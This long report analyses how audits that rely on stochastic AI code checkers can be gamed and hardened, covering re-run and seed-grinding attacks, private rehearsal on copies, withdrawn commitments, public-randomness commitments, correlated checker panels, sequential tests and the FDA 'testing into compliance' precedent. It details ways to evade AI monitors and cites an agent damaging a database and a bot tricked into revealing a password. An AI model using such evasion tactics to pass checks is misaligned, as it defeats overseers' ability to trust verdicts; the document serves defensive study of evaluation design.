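If a one-round protocol has an error probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, trying a trillion messages raises the upper limit on the chance of an error to only about 2⁻⁸⁸, or roughly three in 10²⁷. This limit is the error probability multiplied by the number of attempts, so for a checker with a miss rate of 2%, it reaches 100% after 50 attempts and guarantees nothing. The actual probability of at least one miss in 50 independent runs is 64%.

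An AI checker could borrow the method by deriving its random choices from a secret key and the company's code. If the rest of the computation were repeatable, rerunning it on identical code would always return the same verdict. But the company could add a blank line to the code and get new random choices, with perhaps another 2% chance of a miss. A cheating prover can also get a new challenge by changing its message, but its chance of success remains too small to matter.

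The cryptographic guarantee also applies to every false statement and every feasible way of cheating. A checker's miss rate is only an average, so there may still be code that the checker nearly always misreads. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on heuristic assumptions about the model. They consider it impossible to prove such a system fully sound, because instructions in ordinary language don't always correspond to a precise mathematical function.

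They also tested a problem that does have a precise answer, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash whether proposed colourings of 1,000 random graphs were valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time, and about one in six of the colourings it approved was invalid. Current models are far more capable, but even a checker that missed one violation in a million runs would have an error rate about 10³² times the 2⁻¹²⁸ in the example above.

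## Do fixed seeds and exactly repeatable computation remove the problem?

A re-run attack needs a verdict that varies, so the most direct remedy is a checker that always returns the same verdict on the same code. Someone who calls an evaluation repeatable may be making any of three claims:

- The seed is fixed, so the software starts from the same random choices in every run.
- The computation is bit-exact, so the same inputs and seed produce the same output down to the last digit.
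- Nobody chose the seed because of the verdict it gives.

A checker can use a fixed seed and still not be exactly repeatable. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks*, repeatedly sent the same prompt to the same OpenAI model with a fixed seed and temperature zero, and still got different text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats this remaining variation as a probability distribution. Rounding errors slightly change the model's probabilities, so the same seed can select different tokens on different runs. A company could therefore still gain from re-running such a checker, though probably less than from re-running one that samples freely.

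### Choosing among seeds

Now suppose that the checker is bit-exact and the company may pick any seed as long as its report names it. The company privately runs the checker with seeds 1 to 100. If each seed has an independent 2% chance of missing the banned component, the company has an 87% chance of finding at least one seed that produces a pass, the same as with 100 ordinary runs. If seed 61 produces a pass, the customer will also get a pass every time it repeats the check with that seed, which makes the lucky result look more trustworthy.

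*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service whose outputs anyone can confirm by recomputing them. The client's request sets the seed, and users who want varied answers "may simply vary the seed". Varying the seed is reasonable in ordinary use, but a company that was the client in its own audit could do it to collect 100 valid receipts and show only one. The service publishes every receipt, but a receipt identifies the request only by its hash. A new seed changes the hash, so an outsider couldn't tell that the receipts were for the same code.

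Choosing a seed by its results is a problem when a guarantee depends on the randomness. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) discusses "seed hacking", which it compares to searching for a statistically significant result. If no guarantee depends on the randomness, a developer that tries several seeds and releases the best model can argue that users only care about the model they get. But differentially private training adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data, and the noise protects people less if an attacker knows how the developer picked the seed. An audit also depends on randomness, because the checker's 2% miss rate applies to a seed drawn at random, not to one the company selected because it gave a pass.

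### What exact replay can do now

Bit-exact computation is still useful because it lets the customer confirm that the stated seed produced the stated verdict. Recent work achieves it in several ways.

Cankaya uses software on an ordinary processor to predict the rounding errors of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. The software adds numbers in the same order as the GPU and looks up some results in tables recorded from real chips. In tests on parts of a small Qwen model, it matched every intermediate value in one type of block on four Nvidia GPUs. In the more complex attention block, it matched all 71 million values for a text of 4,000 tokens. To repeat a computation, a verifier needs the exact weights and a record of the conditions that Cankaya held constant in the tests described earlier, such as the batch size. Those conditions cover only the arithmetic,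 so the record for an AI checker would also need to include the seed and sampling settings such as temperature.

Emulation is slow, but a verifier can recompute a small random sample. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 typical responses a day from a large model would take about three high-end processors without emulation overhead, and at least ten times as many with that overhead. If 0.1% of the records were false, a sample of that size would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

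*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the computation so that different GPUs give the same result. Its library, RepOps, calculates the entries of a matrix in parallel but always adds up the terms within each entry in the same order. A client gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, a referee narrows the disagreement to one operation and recomputes only that. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

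Alves and colleagues require everyone to use the same GPU model and software. In their tests, 10,000 runs on two H100 machines matched exactly, and results stayed identical when other jobs competed for the processors. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100. They also found that faulty memory could change the output, so they now require error-correcting memory.

| | Cankaya | Arun and colleagues | Alves and colleagues |
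|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Predict the GPU's rounding in software | Make every GPU add in the same order | Use one GPU model and fixed software |
| GPUs tested | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | H100 |
| Can a different GPU model repeat the run? | Yes, or an ordinary processor | Yes | No |
| Added cost for the original run | Almost none, apart from keeping records | 58% to 218% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 98% for one with 8 billion | About 1.8% |
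| Not yet covered | Training, other makers' chips, and emulation of models that use only part of their network for each token | Lower-precision number formats, and models spread over several GPUs | Calls to outside tools and services |

A commenter on Cankaya's working paper objected that exact replay requires the whole software stack to behave identically, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the data pipeline. One unpredictable component would break it, and any update could too. Cankaya replied that software for running models normally gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training, which is harder to repeat.

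Cankaya's measurements suggest the worry about updates is justified. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software left the results on an A100 unchanged, but going from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. A customer who may want to repeat a check years later therefore has to keep the old software. This seems manageable for one checker but much harder for everything that runs in a data centre. However, a checker that works as an agent also depends on files, tools and time limits, which exact arithmetic doesn't control.

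### Accepting small differences

Where exact replay isn't possible, a verifier can accept any output close enough to its own. Yao and colleagues set an error limit for each operation in the network. They calculated how much rounding error each operation could produce in theory and measured how much it produced on four GPU models. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

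Tight limits matter because an attacker can make a small, permitted change at every step until the answer changes. When Yao and colleagues tried such attacks on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, up to 2.4% succeeded under the theoretical limits. None succeeded under the measured limits, which also produced no false alarms. The method added about 0.3% to the running time.

Even a tight limit may not settle a borderline verdict, because ordinary rounding differences can make a model give different answers on different runs, as they did in the Feynman test. If such a difference decided between a pass and a flag, honest computation within the limits could produce either verdict. The company could then re-run the checker until it got a pass.

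Comparing texts by meaning needs a much looser tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* measured the effect in the scheme described earlier, in which a challenger re-runs a workflow to check a recorded answer. With five re-runs, a fixed threshold accepted all 15 honest answers, but it also accepted most false ones. The study compared it with a threshold calculated separately for each case, equal to the average distance between the challenger's own runs plus one standard deviation:

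| What the dishonest party submits | Caught by the fixed threshold | Caught by the case-by-case threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to an unrelated question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| A wrong answer to the right question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| The best of three wrong answers, judged against one private run | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| The best of four wrong answers, judged against five private runs | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

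The fixed threshold was loose enough to pass nearly any wrong answer to the right question, so these trials can't show how much the cheats gained by choosing among candidates. The case-by-case threshold also accepted all 15 honest answers, but when the challenger made only three re-runs, it rejected three of them.

The cheat in the last row knew the case-by-case rule but had to guess the threshold, because the challenger made its runs only after the cheat had committed. Knowing the threshold in advance wouldn't have saved the cheat in 8 of the 11 cases where the rule caught it, since its own estimate already put its answer above the threshold. In five cases, it was clear from the private runs that the cheat would fail. If the cheat had been free to skip those cases, the rule would have caught it in 6 of the remaining 10. A company has the same option when an evaluation lets it withdraw after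 a private rehearsal.

### Rehearsing on an identical copy

If the checker is bit-exact and its program, settings and seed are all public and fixed, re-running it on unchanged code always gives the same verdict. But the company can run an identical copy and learn the official verdict before submitting. If the copy flags the code, the company can rename a variable or add a blank line and try again. If each edit has an independent 2% chance of making the checker miss the problem, the company needs about 50 versions on average, and the version it submits is certain to pass.

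So making the checker predictable replaces one attack with another. When the checker varies, an offending company can re-run the official test if the rules allow it, but it can't be sure how any one run will turn out. It gains nothing from re-running the official test with a predictable checker, but it can do all its searching in private and then submit once, so a customer that counted official runs would see only one. Cankaya raises a similar problem for treaties, where a cheat could try out attacks on replicas of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably.

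Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured how much a known seed weakens a mathematical check. The check tests whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. Recomputing the product is slow, so the checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which are equal if C is correct. If one row of the correct product is (3, 4) and x is (1, 1), that row gives 3 + 4 = 7. A cheat who knows the seed, and therefore x, can report (8, −1), which also gives 7.

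Alpay and Başaran used a published seed to get the check to accept a result with an error half as large as the correct result. When they corrupted the outputs of four identical machines in the same way, the check accepted all four machines' outputs, which still matched. They now use a published seed only when they can assume that the party reporting the result is honest.

### Deriving the seed from the input

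Alpay and Başaran fix this by calculating x from a hash of the claimed result. Changing any entry then changes x, so the cheat can't tailor the error to a vector known in advance. The same false result failed by a wide margin on all four machines.

An AI checker could similarly take its seed from a hash of the company's code, which would stop the company from picking a seed directly. But the company could still add a comment to the code, calculate the new seed, run its private copy of the checker, and repeat until the code passed. Cryptographers call this *grinding*, which means trying harmless variations of an input until the randomness derived from it gives the desired result.

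How well a derived seed works therefore depends on the checker's error rate. With eight random vectors, Alpay and Başaran's check misses an error at most once in 256 tries, so a cheat would need at least 256 variations on average. Fooling the AI checker in the running example would take only about 50. Mixing a secret key into the hash, as in the resettable proofs described earlier, would stop the company from testing variations on its own copy of the checker, but not from submitting each one to the real checker.

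*VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models that run on several parties' machines, takes its seed from a hash of everyone's commitments, so nobody can calculate the seed until all the commitments are in. But a dishonest party that posts last and can see the others' commitments could try several versions of its own before posting one.

### Committing before the seed exists

A stronger arrangement makes the company commit to everything before anyone can know the seed. In the running example, it could work like this:

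1. The company and the customer agree on a plan. It fixes the checker's model and instructions, the sampling settings, the software and hardware, the batch size, the number of runs and the rule for a pass.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its code and to the plan, which names a future moment for the draw.
3. At that moment, a public source issues a random value that neither side can predict or influence.
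4. Both sides calculate the seed as hash(commitment, random value).
5. The checker runs with that seed, and the customer or someone it trusts can repeat the computation to confirm the verdict.

If the plan calls for one run, an offending company gets one draw with a 2% chance of a miss. It can try other seeds beforehand, but it can't know which seed it will get. Exact repeatability also matters because, if the plan left the batch size open, the company could change it after learning the seed, which might flip a borderline verdict.

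*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a system that uses this order to choose which items in a private dataset an auditor may see. The data's owner commits to a hash of every item and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. The random value comes from drand, a network whose members jointly issue a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict it unless enough members collude.

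The commitment names the current round of drand, and the value issued two rounds later selects the items. A server must reject any commitment that arrives too late, because the owner might already know the value. In tests without a named round, three servers sometimes used different rounds for the same commitment because of small delays, which would have given a dishonest owner more than one sample to choose from. With a named round, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. To backdate a commitment, an owner would need help from every server on the relying party's list.

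Two systems for checking AI training also depend on this order. *OVIG* (2026) chooses which parts of a training run to recompute by combining the provider's commitments with a random value that becomes available only after those commitments are made. *SciCheck* (2026) states that its guarantee holds only if the scientist cannot see the draws "before committing the whole run". Its experiments made the draws at the start of each run, so they did not test this safeguard.

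*SciCheck* also points out a gap in its own commitments. A scientist could commit to segments of one training run and submit a model from another. Similarly, the company in the running example could commit to clean code and sell a different program, so the customer has to check that the program it receives matches the commitment.

### Rehearsal, withdrawal and resubmission

Public randomness makes the draw fair, but the company still chooses what the checker examines. Before committing, it could test a thousand versions of its code with many seeds each, then commit to the version that the checker misses most often. If the checker misses that version 60% of the time, the company has a 60% chance of passing even with a fair draw. The customer could make this rehearsal harder by keeping some of the checker's instructions secret until the company has committed. The customer should then commit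 to those instructions in advance too, because otherwise it could write them afterwards to make the code fail.

The company could also make several commitments and reveal only the one with the best draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which an auditor samples 100. One sample misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but an owner with five hidden attempts can find a sample that misses them 88% of the time. For the AI checker, five commitments raise the chance of a pass from 2% to almost 10%, just as five private runs would. All the commitments can name the same round, so this need not take any longer.

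Their remedy is for the parties to agree on a name for the audit in advance. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the relying party demands a receipt from every server on its list. One honest server is then enough to prevent two valid commitments.

Once the random value is public, the company can still calculate the verdict before the customer does, abandon the audit, and blame a server for not responding. The customer should therefore ask the servers directly whether they hold a commitment under the agreed name. If any of them does, the company must complete that audit or fail it. The company may start again under a new name only if every server confirms that it holds nothing under the old one.

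An honest company can fail under this rule because of a technical fault. In one set of tests, 14 of 140 submissions did not reach all three servers in time, although this happened only when the researchers added delays of 2.5 to 3 seconds between servers. Choosing a later round would give submissions more time to arrive.

Honest companies also still face false alarms, and repeating the computation exactly will only confirm the mistake.

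The naming rule works only if the customer knows who is behind each name. A company can easily generate a new cryptographic key, so it could register again under another identity unless the customer accepts commitments only from accountable organisations. Even then, a company whose code is flagged could change one line and register the new version as a separate audit. That audit would use a new random seed, giving the company another chance to pass, so the customer also needs a rule on when a company may resubmit.

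## How many runs should be mandatory, and how should their verdicts be combined?

Exact replay can only confirm a false alarm, but several independent runs can correct one. They can also catch a violation that a single run would miss. How much they help with each problem depends on how many flags it takes to fail a submission, meaning one complete set of mandatory runs. In the running example, if each run errs independently:

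| Rule | Offending code passes | Honest code fails | Offending code passes at least once in 100 hidden submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 1% | 87% |
| Three runs, one pass is enough | 5.9% | 0.0001% | 99.8% |
| Three runs, majority vote | 0.118% | 0.030% | 11% |
| Three runs, any flag fails | 0.0008% | 2.97% | 0.08% |
| Five runs, two flags fail | 0.00008% | 0.098% | 0.008% |

Under the any-flag rule, offending code passes only if all three runs miss the component, with probability 0.02³. Honest code has to pass all three runs, so its chance of failing is 1 − 0.99³, almost three times the chance in a single run. Under a majority vote, offending code passes if at least two runs miss the component, with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³. A rule that accepts code after any one pass allows the re-run attack.

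Requiring five runs instead of three can improve both error rates. Five runs with one flag allowed let through a tenth as much offending code as three runs with none allowed, and fail about a thirtieth as many honest companies.

None of these rules limits how often the company may submit. With a majority vote, an offending company needs about 845 submissions on average to get a pass. It can abandon each submission after two flags, so this takes about 1,700 runs. At the 6 to 36 cents per scan that Tal and colleagues measured, the total is $100 to $620. The any-flag rule raises the average to 125,000 submissions, but the company can abandon nearly all of them after one run, for a total of $8,000 to $46,000. That is still affordable if a large contract depends on the result. A rule that sets a mandatory number of runs therefore also needs to limit the number of submissions.

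### When one flag should be enough

A majority vote discards the minority verdict as a probable mistake. This makes sense for a checker that catches the component 98% of the time, but not for a violation that appears only occasionally. In Khurdi's approval task, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 84% chance of looking safe in a single run. A majority vote over three runs would raise that to 93%, because two clean runs would outvote the one that recorded the damage. The any-flag rule, under which one flagged run is enough to fail the model, would lower it to 60%.

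A majority vote helps only with violations that each run catches more than half the time. In Wu and colleagues' scans of Pillow, ten runs together found four disclosed flaws, but a typical run found only one of them. A majority vote would probably have discarded most of the four.

The rule should therefore depend on what a flag means. Khurdi's flags recorded real changes to a database, so there was little reason to outvote them. There is more reason to doubt a language model's opinion that some code looks suspicious.

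### Runs that repeat the same mistake

The figures in the table assume that errors are independent across runs. If the checker instead misses the same 2% of violations every time, the miss rate stays at 2% whether there are three runs or thirty. But if false alarms are still independent, the any-flag rule fails 26% of honest companies over thirty runs.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) covers the cases between these extremes. Han considers a system that returns a language model's answer only if all k checks accept it. Each wrong answer has its own probability, α, of fooling a check. The chance that a wrong answer survives all k checks is the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers, which is larger than the kth power of the average α.

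The reason is a survivorship effect. The early checks remove the errors that are easy to catch, so the later ones mostly see errors that are good at fooling them. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong to begin with, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those accepted, if checks are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
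|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

After ten checks, assuming that the checks are independent understates the share of wrong answers by a factor of about 3,000. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and Han has tested the method only on simulated data.

The same formula applies to the any-flag rule. With an average miss rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, three runs would miss 0.30% of violations, compared with 0.0008% if the runs were independent. Ten correlated runs would still miss 0.025%, about 30 times as many as three independent runs.

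Extra checks can make the accepted group worse. In another of Han's examples, correct answers, like errors, vary in how easily they pass, and fewer correct answers than errors pass almost every time. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. Requiring twenty clean runs could similarly remove honest companies with unusual code faster than it removes companies with the best-hidden violations.

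A relying party can estimate the correlation before deciding how many runs to require. Han shows that two runs on each of many known violations are enough. Suppose a single run misses 2% of the violations on average, and both runs miss 0.6%. If the runs were independent, both would miss only 0.04%, so the correlation is (0.6 − 0.04) / (2 − 0.04), or about 0.29.

Finding out whether some violations always escape is much harder. Han simulated two checkers that differed only on the hardest tenth of errors, which one accepted every time and the other accepted 97% of the time. Their results looked almost the same with five runs per error and were clearly different only with 50. The known violations also need to resemble those that companies would try to hide, since a checker might do well on textbook cases and still consistently miss other kinds.

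### Using different checkers

If repeated runs miss the same problems, the obvious remedy is to vary the models, prompts or evaluators. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the effect of changing the model, using 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced this overlap, but it made no further difference whether that model came from a different company. The agents worked in sequence, so the 90% may overstate the overlap between checkers that examine code separately.

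Even a varied panel is worth far fewer votes than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

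effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

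The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, so checkers looking for a clearly defined component may share fewer errors.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops and found a similar limit of about 2.6 effective votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which compared 37 models, also found that checking by a model from another family was especially effective.

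These correlations give a rough idea of what a second model could do about the violations that the first always misses. Suppose each model consistently misses 2% of violations, and code passes only if both models pass it. The chance that both miss a violation is 0.02² + φ × 0.02 × 0.98:

| Second check | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|
| The same model again | 2% |
| Another model from the same family (φ = 0.53) | 1.1% |
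| A model from another family (φ = 0.34) | 0.7% |
| A fully independent model | 0.04% |

A second model family would remove about two-thirds of the misses, which no number of extra runs with the first model could do. But correlations measured on shopping labels may not hold for code, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that ranking pairs of models by this kind of correlation can give the wrong order when their failure rates differ. Using two models also adds their false alarms together.

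Human reviewers may give more independent verdicts than models do. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A second evaluator who runs the same model with the same instructions would add very little by comparison.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the first few verdicts already agree. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding after each observation whether to stop. The test tracks the probability of the verdicts so far if the component is present, divided by their probability if it is absent.

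In the running example, the ratio starts at 1. A flag multiplies it by 0.98/0.01, or 98, and a pass multiplies it by 0.02/0.99, or about 0.02. If the customer wants both error rates to be about 0.1%, the code fails when the ratio reaches 999 and passes when it falls to 0.001:

- **Flag, flag:** 98 × 98 = 9,604, so the code fails.
- **Pass, pass:** 0.0202 × 0.0202 = 0.0004, so the code passes.
- **Flag, pass:** 98 × 0.0202 = 1.98, so the checker runs again.
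- **Flag, pass, pass, pass:** the ratio is 0.0008, so the code passes.

The test usually ends when one verdict leads the other by two. Offending code passes 0.042% of the time and honest code fails 0.010% of the time. Both rates are about a third of those for a majority vote over three runs. The test needs about 2.1 runs on average. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves that no other test between two such possibilities can match its error rates with fewer observations on average.

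The ratio also explains why the anytime-valid methods described earlier work. When the code is honest, the next run multiplies the ratio by 98 with probability 0.01 and by 0.0202 with probability 0.99, for an average of exactly 1. The ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching $1,000, however long the game lasts. If the customer fails code only when the ratio reaches 1,000, it will wrongly fail at most 0.1% of honest submissions, even if it checks after every run.

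Modern anytime-valid tests generalise this idea. *CELEUS* (2026) uses it to stop evaluating a model once the estimated score is precise enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that their version, which treats the test as a series of bets, becomes Wald's test when the bets are optimal.

An evaluation may also need to show that a model breaks a rule less often than some limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers until an interval around the violation rate lies entirely above or below the limit. By the paper's formula, certifying a rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes about 300 answers, even if none contains a violation. A ratio test that compares a rate of 10% with one of 2% needs only 36 answers without a violation for the same confidence. Because the number of runs depends so much on the method, a relying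 party that prescribes "sequential testing" should name the exact test.

Sequential tests have the same two problems as fixed numbers of runs. If the checker always misses a company's violation, Wald's test stops after two passes and approves the code. If the company can hide failed submissions, it has about a 4% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) suggests a way to handle the second problem. Its method tests which of a model's possible answers is dominant, and divides the allowed error among the answers in the order they appear to keep the total within a fixed limit. A customer could similarly allot half of its acceptable risk of a wrongful pass to a company's first submission, a quarter to the second, and so on. Each new submission would then need stronger evidence to pass. This works only if the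 customer knows about all the earlier submissions.

Some cases may need a better test instead of more runs of the same one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers a system with a fast, unreliable check and a slow, dependable one, such as expert review. The best policy sets two thresholds on the fast check's score. It accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower threshold, and sends the rest to the dependable check. Similarly, code that gets mixed verdicts from an AI checker could go to a human reviewer.

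### Repeated checking in practice

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) measures how well a panel of repeated checks works. One model writes a response, and n copies of a checker vote on it separately. The model keeps writing new responses until at least k of the copies approve one.

They tried this on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer, which led the model to give a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the other, a customer service bot running GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, but a trick question got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 trials. Watts and Sokol used six checkers and continued until they had 1,000 accepted responses for each task:

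| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Failure rate with six checkers | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Responses written for 1,000 accepted | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Cost compared with no checkers | 6.6 times | About 10.8 times |

The paper reports the cost for the maths problem, and the paper's formula and prices give the cost for the password task. Checking a response about the password cost more than writing it.

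The paper gives the approval threshold as four of the six checkers, but its predictions fit a threshold of three. For the maths problem, its simpler formula predicts a failure rate of about 15% if three approvals are enough and 3.7% if four are required. The measured rate was 15.6%. The predictions for the password task show the same pattern. The experiments therefore probably accepted responses on a tied vote, and a stricter rule might have led to far fewer failures.

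Watts and Sokol also estimate the cost of adding enough checkers to reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion. For the maths problem, this would cost about 50 times as much as using no checkers if all bad responses are equally easy to catch, and 109 times as much if some are harder to catch. For the password task, the estimates are 41 and 160 times. Watts and Sokol extrapolated these figures from at most 100 sample responses, which are too few to show whether one response in a million would fool every checker. The method can reach such low rates only if the response that checkers approve most often is safe, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this.

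Their procedure resembles a company that resubmits until it passes, except that the model sometimes writes a good response, and the checkers favour those. A company that intends to keep the banned component submits only bad versions. With the same panel and unlimited attempts, it would eventually pass, and every accepted version would contain the component.

### "Testing into compliance" in the drug industry

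The closest regulatory precedent for the re-run attack comes from drug manufacturing. Drug manufacturers test samples of each batch before selling it, and many do the testing themselves. A manufacturer that gets a bad result has an incentive to test again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found firms that repeated a test until it passed and disregarded the failures, a practice known as "testing into compliance".

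The leading case is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*. The US government sued Barr, a maker of generic drugs, in 1992, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled in 1993. When a chemical test gave a result outside the permitted range and the laboratory found no explanation, Barr had two more analysts test the same sample. It released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the range.

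The court rejected this procedure, even though other firms used similar ones. It held that a manufacturer can't justify releasing a batch when only half or two-thirds of the tests pass. For example, Barr's rule would allow it to release a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% of the stated strength when the permitted range was 90% to 110%. An expert witness pointed out that these results are so close together that the true value could easily be below 90%.

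The government had argued for something close to an any-flag rule, under which one failing result that nobody can explain is enough to reject the batch. The court found this too extreme. It also declined to set a universal number of retests, because that depends on the test and on the product's history. But it said that retesting has to stop at a point chosen in advance, and that the passes have to outweigh the failure. Citing an FDA inspector's testimony, the court said that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough, but seven out of eight might be.

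The court ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had completed new studies of how it made them. Retesting was only one reason, since the court also criticised Barr's investigations, sampling and cleaning procedures. A later consent order required Barr to tell the FDA about every failing result for the products it reintroduced, according to Pink Sheet's *BARR LABS OUT-OF-SPEC TEST RESULTS FOR ALL REINTRODUCED PRODUCTS MUST BE REPORTED*. The ruling also influenced the rest of the industry, because the FDA included parts of it in its guide for laboratory inspectors that August, according to the same publication's *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS*.

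The current advice is in the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The guidance itself is not binding, though it explains regulations that are. After a failing result, a manufacturer should proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Look for a laboratory error.** The analyst keeps the tested solutions, and a supervisor checks the calculations, instruments and materials. The laboratory may discard the result only if it can document an error that would explain it.
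2. **Investigate production.** If the laboratory finds no error, the manufacturer looks for a fault in how it made the batch, and considers whether other batches have the same problem.
3. **Retest within a fixed limit.** A written procedure sets the maximum number of retests in advance, and nobody may change it because of the results. A different analyst often does the retests.
4. **Decide using every result.** If the laboratory has found no error, passing retests don't cancel the original failure. The quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, must see all of the results.

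The guidance also says that an analyst who spills a sample should record the accident immediately and stop, instead of finishing the test to see how it turns out. Otherwise the analyst could blame the spill only if the result was bad. The rules for an AI evaluation could likewise require the company to report a technical fault before anyone sees the verdict.

### Why an average can hide a failure

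The FDA allows a manufacturer to average several measurements if the test method specified this from the start. The method must fix the number of measurements and how much their values may differ, and the whole set then counts as one test with one result. A mandatory set of three AI runs would work the same way.

A manufacturer may not average a failing result with later retests to get a value within the range. The guidance gives two examples in which the average is exactly 90, the lowest permitted value. Results of 89, 90 and 91 tend to confirm the failure, because they all suggest a strength close to the limit. Results of 80, 85 and 105 vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable. The quality unit therefore needs the individual results as well as the average.

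The guidance also describes a failure that a manufacturer might reasonably overrule. The first result is 89.5, seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1, and a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch. This happens to be seven passes out of eight, the ratio the court in Barr thought might be enough.

A similar procedure could reduce false alarms in the running example. Suppose the checker runs three times, and any flag leads to an investigation and seven more runs, all of which must pass. If errors are independent, only 0.2% of honest companies would fail, compared with 2.97% under the any-flag rule alone. The chance that offending code passes would remain 0.0008%, because the checker is very unlikely to miss it in all seven extra runs.

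The same seven retests would be a poor safeguard for Khurdi's approval task, because Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 30% chance of getting through all seven without doing damage. The FDA makes a similar distinction for tests of whether a drug is evenly mixed. These tests measure variation within the product, so averaging the results or dismissing an unusual one as an outlier is inappropriate. An AI agent's variation from run to run is also a property of the product.

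### How AI runs differ from chemical samples

A laboratory can run only so many chemical tests before it uses up the original sample, but a company can copy its code exactly and test it any number of times. However, exact copying removes one common excuse for a second test. A drug manufacturer can sometimes show that its first sample didn't represent the batch, but a company whose code matches its commitment can't argue that the checker examined an unrepresentative copy.

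Failures are also investigated differently, because a laboratory error may have a physical cause, such as a badly diluted solution, while an AI checker's false alarm may result only from an unlucky random draw. With exact replay, an investigator can reproduce that draw but may still be unable to explain it. However, a checker's flag can be more informative than a chemical result of 89%, which doesn't show what went wrong, because the checker can identify the lines of code it flagged and a person can read them. If the customer isn't allowed to see the code, both sides would need to agree on someone who can review it.

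A second analyst offers some protection against the first one's mistakes, but running the same model again is more like having the same analyst repeat the test with the same misunderstandings. Laboratories also check their instruments against reference materials of known strength. A customer could similarly have the checker examine programs with known violations alongside the company's code, although a checker that does well on those programs could still repeatedly miss a violation in the company's code.

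The tested company can also test edited versions of its code before choosing one to submit. If the checker misses the chosen version in 90% of runs, that version will pass three runs under the any-flag rule 73% of the time.

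## Can advance registration and complete run records expose discarded results?

A rule that requires three runs protects the customer only if the company can't discard a failed set and start again. With both advance registration and a ledger, the customer can notice a discarded set by comparing the results that should exist with the runs that took place. If the company registers three runs and the ledger contains two passes and an aborted run, the customer can ask why one run was aborted.

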